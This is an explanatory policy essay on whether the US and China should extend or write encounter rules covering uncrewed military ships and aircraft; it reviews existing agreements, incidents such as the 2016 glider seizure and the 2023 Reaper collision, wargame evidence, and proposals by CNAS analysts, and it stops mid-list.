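# Should the US and China agree rules for encounters between uncrewed military platforms?

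## The encounter rules now in force and what they leave out

Encounter rules are agreements on how military ships and aircraft from different countries should behave when they meet in peacetime. They cover how much distance ships keep, which signals they exchange, and which actions they avoid, such as aiming a gun at the other ship or shining a searchlight onto its bridge. The United States has had such rules with Moscow since 1972 and with Beijing since 2014. Diplomats class them as confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of unintended conflict without limiting weapons.

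Nearly all of these rules assume that both craft have people aboard, and that assumption is becoming less accurate. Vincent (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* that the strike group of the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt had deployed on 8 October with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, called the deployment a first. The carrier stopped at Yokosuka, Japan, on 16 October on its way to the Middle East, so the voyage included the western Pacific. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by the retired US Navy submariner Thomas Shugart for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that both the US and China had made uncrewed craft a focus of their plans for future ships and aircraft.

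An uncrewed craft is a military aircraft, surface vessel or underwater vehicle with nobody aboard. A remotely piloted craft is steered by a person elsewhere over a communication link, while an autonomous one can continue its task without continuous human control. The difference is mostly in software, and CNAS says an outside observer cannot readily check it. A captain who hails an uncrewed craft by radio therefore does not know whether anyone will hear.

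### INCSEA and its record

INCSEA, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas, is the model for later agreements. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, ships of the two navies bumped one another during the 1960s, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening movements. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. Soviet warships and American destroyers had serious collisions in April 1970, before the talks opened, and again in October 1971. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each because naval staffs treated it as a practical matter.

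The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) sets out the main duties. Ships must obey the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, in letter and spirit, and stay well clear of one another. A ship may shadow another, but not so closely as to "embarrass or endanger" it. Ships must give extra room to any ship that is replenishing at sea or operating aircraft, because it cannot turn freely. "Well clear" has no set distance in metres and is left to the judgement of a competent officer.

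The rules ban simulated attacks because a crew with a launcher pointed at it may have seconds to decide whether it is seeing a drill. Ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft, and aircraft may not rehearse weapons runs on them or perform aerobatics over ships. Ships also may not shine lights on each other's navigation bridges or launch objects towards passing ships.

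The remaining provisions cover how the two sides share information. Ships use agreed special signals to announce what they are doing and what they intend to do, including when they are exercising with a submerged submarine. The two sides give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea and exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's embassies. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review the past year's encounters. The first review led to a protocol that extended the agreement to merchant ships, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that the meetings were still taking place half a century later, after a single missed year during the pandemic.

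The Naval Historical Foundation reports that incidents "dropped off substantially" in INCSEA's first decade. CNAS, citing a 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Neither claim comes with yearly counts, and any such counts should be treated with caution because incidents can go unreported. In a 2022 message to the fleet, the U.S. Navy complained that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the annual reviews. The agreement should also not get all the credit for the decline, since the early 1970s were years of détente.

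INCSEA's best-known failure came in February 1988, when two Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The American ships were inside the Soviet territorial sea, where INCSEA does not apply, so it is arguable whether this was a violation, though CNAS treats this sort of "shouldering" as one. The agreement did not stop a government that had decided to make a point by bumping ships, but it can prevent encounters that neither government wants.

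INCSEA also has no rules for encounters between submarines, at American insistence, so this gap existed long before uncrewed vehicles began operating underwater. Nor does it have a clause on lasers. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) notes that the British and German agreements with Russia also lack one, while all the later agreements of this type forbid hazardous laser use.

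### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement and have instead built up a set of less binding texts. Some American writers oppose an INCSEA agreement with China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the two countries' readings of the law of the sea "cannot be reconciled".

The earliest agreement is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998. It created a forum but set no rules of conduct. Officers from the two sides meet to discuss search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, how to interpret the navigation rules, and how to avoid accidents. Griffiths (2010) observed in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that confrontations and accidents had continued for more than a decade under the agreement.

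Naval leaders next endorsed CUES, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium in Qingdao in April 2014. The US Navy lists 21 participating countries, including China, Japan, the Philippines, Russia and Vietnam. CUES gives navies that do not normally work together a common set of signals, radio procedures and basic manoeuvres. According to a 2015 Marine Link summary, it covers safe speeds and distances, the language used for communication between ships, and what to do if a ship becomes disabled. The code applies to navies. Presidents Obama and Xi promised in 2015 to develop similar norms for coast guards, but six years later the promise had produced no such norms.

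In November 2014 the two defence ministries added a memorandum on rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters. Its annex on surface encounters restates the COLREGs and CUES. It also discourages simulated attacks, firing weapons, shining lights at bridges or cockpits, using lasers, and unsafe approaches by small craft. Under a September 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft, pilots are encouraged to communicate actively, intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres, and both sides should refrain from flying in ways the other could see as provocative.

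The U.S. Navy describes CUES, the memorandum and the supplement as non-binding, and the MMCA as a consultation mechanism that creates no binding procedures. It adds that the supplement creates no new substantive obligations, because most of its contents are already binding under general international law. The binding law beneath the US–China texts is limited to the COLREGs for vessels and, for military aircraft, a duty of "due regard" for the safety of others. The non-binding texts add the list of provocative acts and a shared way of communicating, which are the parts a captain or pilot actually uses. Marine Link reported that the protocols contain exceptions and that Washington and Beijing sometimes interpret them differently.

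### Which craft the definitions cover

Whether an uncrewed craft falls under these texts depends on a handful of defined terms, and the answer differs for aircraft and ships.

INCSEA appears to exclude uncrewed aircraft because of a single word, "manned". In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on and flew in front of an American Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, over the Black Sea, and then struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, wrote that the fighter's actions would have violated INCSEA "if the aircraft had been crewed". Britain's incidents-at-sea agreement with Moscow, signed in 1986 and similarly worded, had the same limit. A protocol published by the UK Government (2021) removes it by deleting "manned" from the agreement's first article.

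The US Navy's handbook defines military aircraft broadly enough to include autonomous ones. It counts any aircraft that a disciplined military crew has "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed". It also says that every agreement on military aircraft applies to the Defense Department's uncrewed ones. A national manual cannot extend a treaty that is limited to crewed aircraft, but the handbook does suggest that Washington would regard its uncrewed aircraft as covered by the 2015 supplement, which concerns military aircraft generally. CUES explicitly mentions uncrewed aircraft, although CNAS expects that it would need updating for fully autonomous ones.

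Ships are harder, because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by the people who command and crew it. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) gives the standard wording. A warship belongs to a state's armed forces and carries marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list commands it, and it is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The requirements for a commander and crew ensure that somebody answerable to the state is responsible for what the ship does.

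A vessel with nobody aboard has no crew manning it, so on a literal reading it cannot be a warship. Shugart reads the existing agreements this way and finds that the 2014 memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships, and that CUES excludes them too. The U.S. Navy uses almost the same definition but concludes that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship, because its commander and crew need not be on board. It says warships "may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated", and an uncrewed system can be designated USS if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means".

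The text supports the American reading to the extent that the definition does not contain the words "on board". The reading also fits the definition's purpose, since an officer in a control room ashore can answer for a ship as well as an officer on its bridge. It works best for remotely piloted vessels. When a vessel runs on its own programming for weeks, who the crew is and in what sense they man it are much less clear, and the reading depends heavily on the phrase "other means". The handbook's definition of a military aircraft includes the word "preprogrammed" to deal with this, but its definition of a warship has no equivalent.

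One navy's manual does not bind another. An American captain may believe that the memorandum protects an uncrewed escort while a Chinese captain believes that it does not, and each would have a reasonable legal argument. This ambiguity is arguably worse than a clear exclusion of uncrewed vessels, because both sides would feel justified in their anger after an incident.

Drafters might be able to treat an uncrewed vessel that fails the warship test as an auxiliary under CUES. The code applies to "naval ships", which include auxiliaries and submarines as well as warships. An auxiliary is a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control, and the definition does not require a crew. This argument is not settled practice, and it applies only to craft that count as vessels. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", as Global ECCO's *Uncrewed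 and Autonomous Systems* points out, and national definitions of "vessel" are loose. The US Navy distinguishes uncrewed systems flagged as ships from those that a larger vessel launches. It claims immunity from foreign jurisdiction for both, but that immunity does not determine how close another ship may pass. China challenged the claim in practice in December 2016 by seizing an American underwater vehicle.

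| Text | Parties | Legal force | Uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA (1972) | US and Soviet Union, now Russia | Binding | Not uncrewed aircraft, on Shugart's reading |
| COLREGs (1972) | Multilateral | Binding | Apply to those that count as vessels, in the US Navy's view |
| MMCA (1998) | US and China | Consultation only | No rules of conduct to apply |
| CUES (2014) | 21 countries | Non-binding | Mentions aircraft; excludes uncrewed warships, per Shugart |
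| Memorandum (2014) | US and China | Non-binding | Appears to exclude uncrewed warships, per Shugart |
| Supplement (2015) | US and China | Non-binding | Ambiguous for aircraft, per Shugart |

### Duties without a crew, and harms without a name

Even if both governments accepted that the rules cover every uncrewed craft, much of the text would not work, because it prescribes things that people do.

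The COLREGs require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. An operator watching a camera feed from another continent might satisfy that, but a vessel that relies on radar and image-recognition software has nobody watching or listening. Shugart lists other parts of the regulations that need amending for remotely operated and autonomous vessels, including those on lights, shapes, sound signals and distress signals. He also includes the role of the ship's master and the responsibility of a remote operator, which concern blame as well as navigation.

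Communication is a bigger problem for the US–China texts, because they depend on it. The memorandum urges early and active communication, and CUES is largely a code for how to communicate. Shugart notes that uncrewed craft may not have the equipment to talk on the usual frequencies, and that CUES provides no means of communicating with them or between them. If an American destroyer's crew hails an uncrewed Chinese vessel and gets no reply, they cannot tell whether it lacks a radio or its operators are choosing not to answer. Shugart also finds the 2015 supplement's provisions on avoiding collisions in the air ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft, with little guidance for when two of them meet.

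The rules also rely on human judgement. An officer can interpret "well clear", or the "greatest caution and prudence" that INCSEA expects of pilots, but an autonomous craft needs a number or an equivalent programmed rule. Its programmers have to choose it, and the crew of the other ship does not know what they chose.

Uncrewed craft can carry out some duties that seem to require a crew. A ship's commander, for example, must help people in distress at sea. In the summer of 2026, as Vincent reported, the US Navy used a Corsair, a small uncrewed surface vessel, to rescue the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz. Drafters should therefore consider each duty separately rather than exempt uncrewed craft from every duty written for crews.

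The prohibitions have a similar defect. They protect people, especially their eyes, by banning searchlights aimed at bridges and lasers aimed at personnel. But another ship can blind an uncrewed vessel's cameras and navigation sensors or jam its control link. Shugart found no guidance in the 2014 memorandum against these or other kinds of interference with the vessel's systems.

Jamming is the more serious omission because it can cut the link to a remotely piloted craft, leaving the operator unable to make it follow any rule. The craft then does whatever its makers programmed it to do when the link is lost, which might be to stop, circle, head home or carry on. If it turns across the bow of the ship that jammed it, the ship's crew may mistake the turn for an attack, not realizing that their jamming caused it.

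A Cold War agreement offers a precedent, though China is not party to it. The 1989 US–Soviet agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990), covers four dangerous practices. They include hazardous use of lasers, which INCSEA had left out, and hazardous interference with command and control networks. The negotiators had crewed forces in mind, but an uncrewed platform's control link is plainly a command and control network.

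### The collision regulations and the code for autonomous ships

That leaves the COLREGs as the only binding text that covers at least some uncrewed vessels on both sides. The U.S. Navy applies them to any uncrewed system that counts as a vessel, meaning watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A ship-sized surface vessel easily meets that definition, but an underwater glider that carries only instruments may not.

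The COLREGs also offer only modest protection. They set out which vessel must give way, but they do not cover simulated attacks or jamming. CNAS records several occasions on which Chinese warships breached the regulations and risked colliding with American warships.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is writing a code for autonomous ships that should eventually clear up some of the questions about lookouts and masters. In early 2024, according to CNAS, the IMO planned voluntary guidance for 2025 and mandatory rules for 2028. Those dates have since slipped, and in late 2026 no mandatory code is in force. The code is for merchant shipping, where the owner of an autonomous vessel wants other ships to see it, identify it and keep out of its way. It may well give navies usable definitions of a remote operator or a standard light for an uncrewed vessel.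 There is no reason for a merchant code to cover ships that shadow each other on purpose, so navies will have to write those rules themselves.

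## What incidents show about the danger

Uncrewed craft need their own rules only if they make encounters more dangerous than those between crewed craft already are. *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, argues that they do, though it focuses mainly on autonomous craft.

They first argue that a program that works well in tests can fail badly in conditions its makers did not plan for, and that a tense meeting at sea is full of such conditions. A captain can act on a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can set an order aside when it no longer makes sense. An autonomous craft follows its programming regardless. Even without malfunctioning, it can cause trouble by doing exactly what its programmers specified in a situation they never imagined, and it might need only to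 enter another state's waters to do so.

If an autonomous vessel fires on a warship, the warship's government has to judge whether the other country's leaders ordered the shot or were surprised by it too. Those leaders may also be unable to stop the vessel from doing more. Militaries want autonomy partly so that a craft can keep operating without a communication link, but without that link it cannot receive an order to return.

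Horowitz and Scharre concede that crewed forces have the same problems. Governments also misread the actions of each other's captains, and British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after a treaty had ended their war, because the news travelled slowly. Their 2021 claim that no AI system understood broad guidance is now out of date, since language models routinely follow such instructions, though a patrol boat may well run on much simpler software. Their remaining claim is that autonomy makes old dangers worse, and the record of incidents is the obvious place to check it.

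### The glider seized off Subic Bay

The best-documented case between the United States and China involved an underwater glider, a slow, unarmed vehicle that collects ocean data. On 15 December 2016, the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship, was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. They had been measuring the water's temperature and saltiness and the speed of sound through it. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship launched a small boat, and its crew took one of the gliders while the American sailors watched.

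The Bowditch's crew radioed the Chinese ship to ask for the glider back. According to the Pentagon's first statement, reproduced by Small Wars Journal, the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the request. Cronk's *Chinese seize US Navy underwater drone in South China Sea* reported that the Pentagon went public the next day, saying China had acted unlawfully and demanding the glider's immediate return. The glider was not especially valuable. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese warship seizes US Navy drone* put its price at about $150,000. The article also quoted an American official who said the glider carried a notice in English that it was US property and should stay in the water.

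China said its navy had detained an unknown craft to identify it, according to *Regulatory Obsolescence in the Technological Age*, an article in the Ocean Yearbook. On 18 December the defence ministry announced that it would hand over the glider in an "appropriate manner". When a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, was asked whether the glider had been used for spying, she told reporters to ask the US military, in an answer reproduced in *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017). She added that American ships and aircraft had been conducting reconnaissance and military surveys in "waters facing China", and that this threatened China's security. On 19 December the Chinese ship handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin, close to where it had been taken.

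The identification story is hard to believe, because the glider's owner was on the scene retrieving it and asked for it by radio. The seizure was therefore deliberate, but it is not clear who decided on it. Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, pointed out that it took place well outside the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea on its official maps, and that Beijing did not claim jurisdiction over the spot. He called it "a purely political act". He also thought the quick and fairly good-tempered return suggested that the top leadership might not have approved it. Horowitz and Scharre expect this uncertainty about intent from autonomous craft, but here it arose from the actions of a crewed ship.

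The 2014 memorandum, as Shugart notes, already said that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. That protected the glider only if a glider counts as a military vessel. A clear answer on that point might have restrained a Chinese captain acting on his own initiative, but it would have done much less if the order came from Beijing.

### Vessel or equipment

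The legal dispute was about sovereign immunity, the rule that one state may not board, seize or search another state's warships and government vessels. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". Within a day, two American naval lawyers agreed in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* (Kraska and Pedrozo, 2016). They reasoned, according to The Diplomat's *US-China underwater drone incident legal grey areas* (2017), that the glider was an American vessel operating legitimately at sea, so China had no more right to take it than to take the Bowditch.

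The contrary view is that a glider is part of the Bowditch's equipment, since it carries only instruments and a sailor can lift it into a small boat. No treaty settles the matter. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* calls the law "not entirely settled" and suggests it is moving towards letting each state decide which of its craft are ships. Other states could still contest such a decision by protesting or by how they treat the craft.

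China's conduct fits the equipment view. It apparently did not protest when Indonesia seized a Chinese glider, although it does protest when Indonesia detains Chinese fishing boats. This is weak evidence, because China may have preferred not to discuss what the glider was doing there.

Whether an uncrewed craft is legally a vessel or equipment matters less than it appears. Equipment also has an owner, and a navy that knows whose it is has no obvious right to keep it. Sovereign immunity does make a seizure more serious, because taking a sovereign vessel is an affront to the state, while taking equipment is closer to a property dispute. Drafters could avoid the question by barring each navy from picking up the other's uncrewed craft.

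### A shootdown, two seizures and a collision

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost $130 million. President Trump called off a planned retaliatory military strike, and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump explained, "We had nobody in the drone", and said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" (quoted in Erik Lin-Greenberg, *Wargame of Drones*, 2022).

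Iran fired on the aircraft on purpose. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace, and encounter rules do not settle where a border runs. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is probably right, but the retaliatory strike was far enough along that the president had to cancel it, so a wider war may have been close.

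Three years later Iran tried to seize American sail drones, small uncrewed boats that carry cameras and sensors. According to Seapower's *5th Fleet ships free Saildrone USVs from Iranian navy ship*, Iran failed to capture one in the Gulf in late August 2022. Two days later, on 1 September, the Iranian frigate Jamaran seized two others in the Red Sea. US warships intercepted the frigate, and it returned both boats the next day. The US Navy said that the boats were unarmed and had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane. Two attempts in three days are unlikely to have been a misunderstanding. Washington and Tehran have no incidents-at-sea agreement, and one probably would not have stopped Iran.

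In March 2023, a Russian fighter harassing an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea collided with it and brought it down. The harassment was plainly deliberate, but the collision may have been a mistake, since hitting another aircraft endangers the pilot who does it. CNAS judges that agreed rules would probably not have prevented the incident. That is persuasive about the harassment but less so about the collision, because a pilot under orders to stay a fixed distance from the Reaper while harassing it would have been much less likely to hit it.

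In all these cases, people on the other side chose to interfere with an uncrewed craft. None of the incidents began with the craft doing something its owner did not intend.

### Encounters with Chinese warships in 2025 and 2026

No seizure, collision or shootdown involving American and Chinese military uncrewed craft appears to be on the public record for 2025 or 2026. But opportunities for such incidents are increasing. Zhang (2026), in *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines*, reported a Chinese think tank's finding that American surveillance of the South China Sea is moving towards uncrewed aircraft. The same think tank counted about 1,200 missions by large reconnaissance aircraft over the sea in 2025, according to *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper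 also quoted a Chinese expert who listed greater use of uncrewed platforms among the things that could destabilise the region.

The closest thing to a test so far involves a private Californian company, Seasats, which makes the Lightfish, a 12-foot solar-assisted boat that can cross the Pacific by itself. In June 2025 the Chinese destroyer Nanchang came within metres of a Lightfish about 330 miles northwest of Guam and shadowed it for 20 minutes, the company's chief executive, Mike Flanigan, said in Breaking Defense's *USV maker Seasats says drone came within meters of Chinese warship* (2025). The boat was broadcasting its position on the tracking system that ships use to avoid collisions. It reported spotting another vessel, but none of its tampering alarms went off, and the company only found out afterwards what had happened.

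A Lightfish drone boat met a Chinese corvette in the Taiwan Strait in May 2026. *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that on 15 June a Lightfish came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer about 73 miles northwest of Luzon. This time the company's staff knew about the encounter at once. The destroyer changed course and seemed to observe the boat, but did not fire. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* notes that both governments responded officially to the footage, and accuses the firm of baiting warships to impress investors.

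These meetings ended quietly, but a Chinese captain has good reason to be nervous about a small boat with nobody aboard. Ukraine has used such boats to attack Russian warships, and the United States first used them in combat on 12 July 2026, against Iranian targets that included a small submarine. The American boats were Corsairs, the same model as the rescue boat in the Strait of Hormuz, and a captain cannot tell from the outside whether one is on a rescue or carrying explosives. Altman and Rogoway add that a tracking signal does not prove who owns a boat, and neither does a flag or a name painted on the hull.

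Flanigan's rule is that uncrewed boats should always keep out of the way of crewed ships and follow the COLREGs wherever possible. Agreed rules could help most in encounters like the Lightfish ones, where neither side seems to have wanted trouble and the main danger was misjudgment. But the existing agreements between the two militaries would not apply to a company's boat, even if a warship's crew might mistake it for a US Navy boat.

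The glider and the sail drones are also the only craft in these cases that crossed an ocean on their own programming. The Global Hawk and the Reaper had operators at a ground station. The glider and the sail drones used their limited autonomy to hold a course or a patrol area while they gathered data, and they did nothing that provoked the other side. These incidents therefore show a good deal about how states treat uncrewed craft, but almost nothing about how autonomous craft behave under pressure. The record may also be skewed, because governments publicise seizures and shootdowns to complain about them but have little reason to announce that their own software nearly caused a collision. The dangers that Horowitz and Scharre describe remain largely untested, so the record doesn't show that they are small.

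### Whether losing a machine calms a crisis

Some analysts think uncrewed craft make crises safer, because a government that loses one has no deaths to avenge. Shugart, who wants new rules, accepts that a state could relieve tension by hitting another's uncrewed equipment without starting a war. On this view, some harassment is tolerable, and rules that stopped it might push states towards crewed targets.

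Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast is suggestive, but real incidents always differ in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which the incidents differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played American planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same event. The fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had fallen inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

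None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew also sent troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies, a further risk of escalation that losing a drone does not create. Still, most of the drone teams worried that a weak response would invite further attacks.

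Seven games is a very small sample. Even if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three strike decisions would have fallen on exactly the three teams with crewed aircraft about once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from the games, and he supplemented them with a survey of 158 American military officers. The officers read a similar scenario and chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot was rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

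The players and the officers were all American, none of them had to answer to voters, and no opposing team could retaliate. A more important limit for encounter rules is that the experiments concern the side that loses a machine. In many encounters at sea, the other party is a crewed ship. If an uncrewed boat rams a destroyer and kills sailors, their deaths will be no easier to accept because the boat was empty.

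Restraint after a loss could also encourage more attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he told an audience that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense. Nobody has the data to judge whether the lower intensity outweighs the higher frequency. If uncrewed craft halved the chance that an incident escalates but tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk of escalation would rise by half.

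### RAND's wargame

However, RAND, an American research organisation, found in a 2020 wargame that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The wargame, described in the report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and Japan all had large numbers of these systems. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that the other side wants to back down.

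The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, has published an account of the game's moves. China's AI system ordered a blockade of Japan but sent only one destroyer to one port, and the American players could not make sense of this. The blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, during which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. China then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Nobody had died yet, and China's players may have thought they were running little risk. The American and Japanese players decided to tolerate no more and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a mass missile attack on their fleets.

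This was a single game with no comparison group, and it began well past the point where peacetime encounter rules would matter. It is better evidence that such a sequence is possible than that it is likely.

The RAND game also contradicts Lin-Greenberg less than it first seems to. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. A Predator flown by a pilot on the ground is the safer combination, so the calming effect in Lin-Greenberg's experiments may not extend to autonomous craft. The players' losses also differed. Lin-Greenberg's teams lost one drone, and he warned that repeated attacks could wear down restraint. The American and Japanese players in RAND's game had already lost an uncrewed ship and several uncrewed aircraft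 when they chose to sink a crewed submarine.

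## What new rules would say and how compliance could be checked

In their 2021 CNAS report, which warned about autonomous craft, Horowitz and Scharre also outlined an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, offering it as an idea to examine rather than a recommendation. Governments would agree in writing how their autonomous military craft behave around other countries' forces, especially in the air and at sea. They would tell each other about possible deployments in disputed areas. Their militaries would also have a way to consult about questions that came up, perhaps including a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not need to be legally binding or as formal as INCSEA.

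### Prize law and the submarine

Besides INCSEA, they drew on prize law, the rules for capturing ships in wartime, which began in the twelfth century and which European states developed more fully between the fifteenth and the nineteenth. A captain at sea was out of his government's reach for weeks, much as an autonomous craft may be out of its operators' reach. So states settled in advance which ships he could attack, how ships should identify themselves, when he could seize cargo and what he owed to a captured crew. Prize law is a good analogy for the problem but a weaker one for the remedy. To keep a captured ship, a captain had to satisfy a prize court, so his income depended on following the rules. An autonomous craft has no income to lose, so any incentive has to work on the government that programs it.

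Horowitz and Scharre wrote that the rules would ideally be self-enforcing, meaning that a state would harm itself by breaking them. Some laws of war work this way. An army that kills soldiers who try to surrender gives the enemy a reason to keep fighting rather than surrender, and an army that fakes surrender gives the enemy a reason to stop accepting it. Collision rules are similar, because a vessel that ignores them is likely to collide with another. But the incentive is weaker for a side risking a cheap boat than for one risking a frigate and its crew.

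Governments tried and failed to regulate submarines in the First World War. To follow prize law, a submarine had to surface, which exposed it to attack. The rules did not adapt to the new craft and the advantage of breaking them was too great, so the war brought unrestricted submarine warfare. Requiring every underwater vehicle to broadcast its position would repeat the mistake, because a navy could not obey the rule and still use its vehicles for covert surveillance.

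Notice of deployments has a milder form of the same problem, because the other side learns where to look. It suits surface vessels, which the other navy will see anyway. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (2014) already gives the two defence ministries a channel that could carry such notices. Under the memorandum, neither side is supposed to pass the other's notifications to third parties without written consent. Washington would therefore need Beijing's agreement before using a Chinese notice to warn Manila of a Chinese deployment near the Philippines.

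### Markings, closed areas and declarations

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that craft could show how autonomous they are through paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. They compared this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles under it. But an observer can see the missiles, whereas a painted stripe proves nothing about a craft's software. "Levels of autonomy" are also hard to define for a craft that switches between modes. Operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign captain would find those systems even harder to understand. The CNAS report warns that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

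States might instead close some areas to autonomous craft, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and other countries' exclusive economic zones, where the coastal state controls resources out to 200 nautical miles. Governments disagree about who has which rights in the riskiest of these areas. The United States insists that it may operate military craft in China's zone, so it would find it hard to sign a rule that kept some of them out. Shugart later proposed a more modest rule, under which both sides would define types of area where uncrewed craft go unarmed, and either military could announce such an area during a crisis. This avoids a permanent concession but relies on both militaries showing restraint during a crisis, when it is hardest to do so.

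If no agreement is possible, a government can announce its own rules. For example, Horowitz and Scharre suggest it could declare that its autonomous craft will fire back if fired on but will not fire first. If every country adopted this "shoot-second posture", no craft would start shooting. They liken such announcements to telling other drivers that you will keep to the right. That works where both sides only need to match each other's behaviour. Shooting second also requires sensors that can recognise an attack. If one craft mistakes a flare for gunfire and shoots, the other will follow its own rule and shoot back.

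Kahn (2023) argued in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that the time for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement had come, because the technology was mature enough for armed forces to use but governments could still influence what military forms it took. They have less influence now that uncrewed boats are used in combat and operate with carrier groups. Her call for a procedure to follow after an accident is more durable. The procedure would set out what the governments involved should do next and give them a way to back down, which conduct rules alone do not provide.

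### Shugart's three routes

Shugart's 2024 report proposed changes to specific texts, with draft wording for each in an appendix. It treats remotely piloted and autonomous craft together. A participant in the project defended this choice in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, arguing in part that many remotely piloted craft will probably switch to autonomous operation when they lose their link.

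Shugart proposes that the United States begin by announcing unilaterally that it applies the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 supplement and CUES to uncrewed vessels and aircraft, while reserving the right to suspend this at any time. He would like allies and partners that have joined CUES to make matching announcements, and his CNAS report names nine, including Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia and Australia. This would let Washington and its partners define the problem first, though he concedes that their doing so might make Beijing more suspicious.

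He told Breaking Defense, in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. The article compares the policy to careful driving, which lowers your risk even among reckless drivers. This is a fair argument about accidents but a less convincing one about harassment, because a captain who knows that American boats always give way can push them off course whenever he likes. A declaration also cannot stop others from jamming the boats.

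The next step would be small amendments, negotiated through the existing maritime talks, that explicitly extend the current texts to uncrewed craft. Both governments would also state that they will follow existing international guidance as far as practicable until the UN's shipping and aviation agencies revise it. These short additions would be worthwhile because they would end the argument over whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship. But "as far as practicable" lets each side decide what its software can manage, and the UN shipping agency's code is behind schedule.

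The fuller set of rules would take longer, and Shugart's horizon is five to fifteen years. It would:

- provide working radio frequencies, where feasible, so that crewed ships and aircraft can communicate with uncrewed ones
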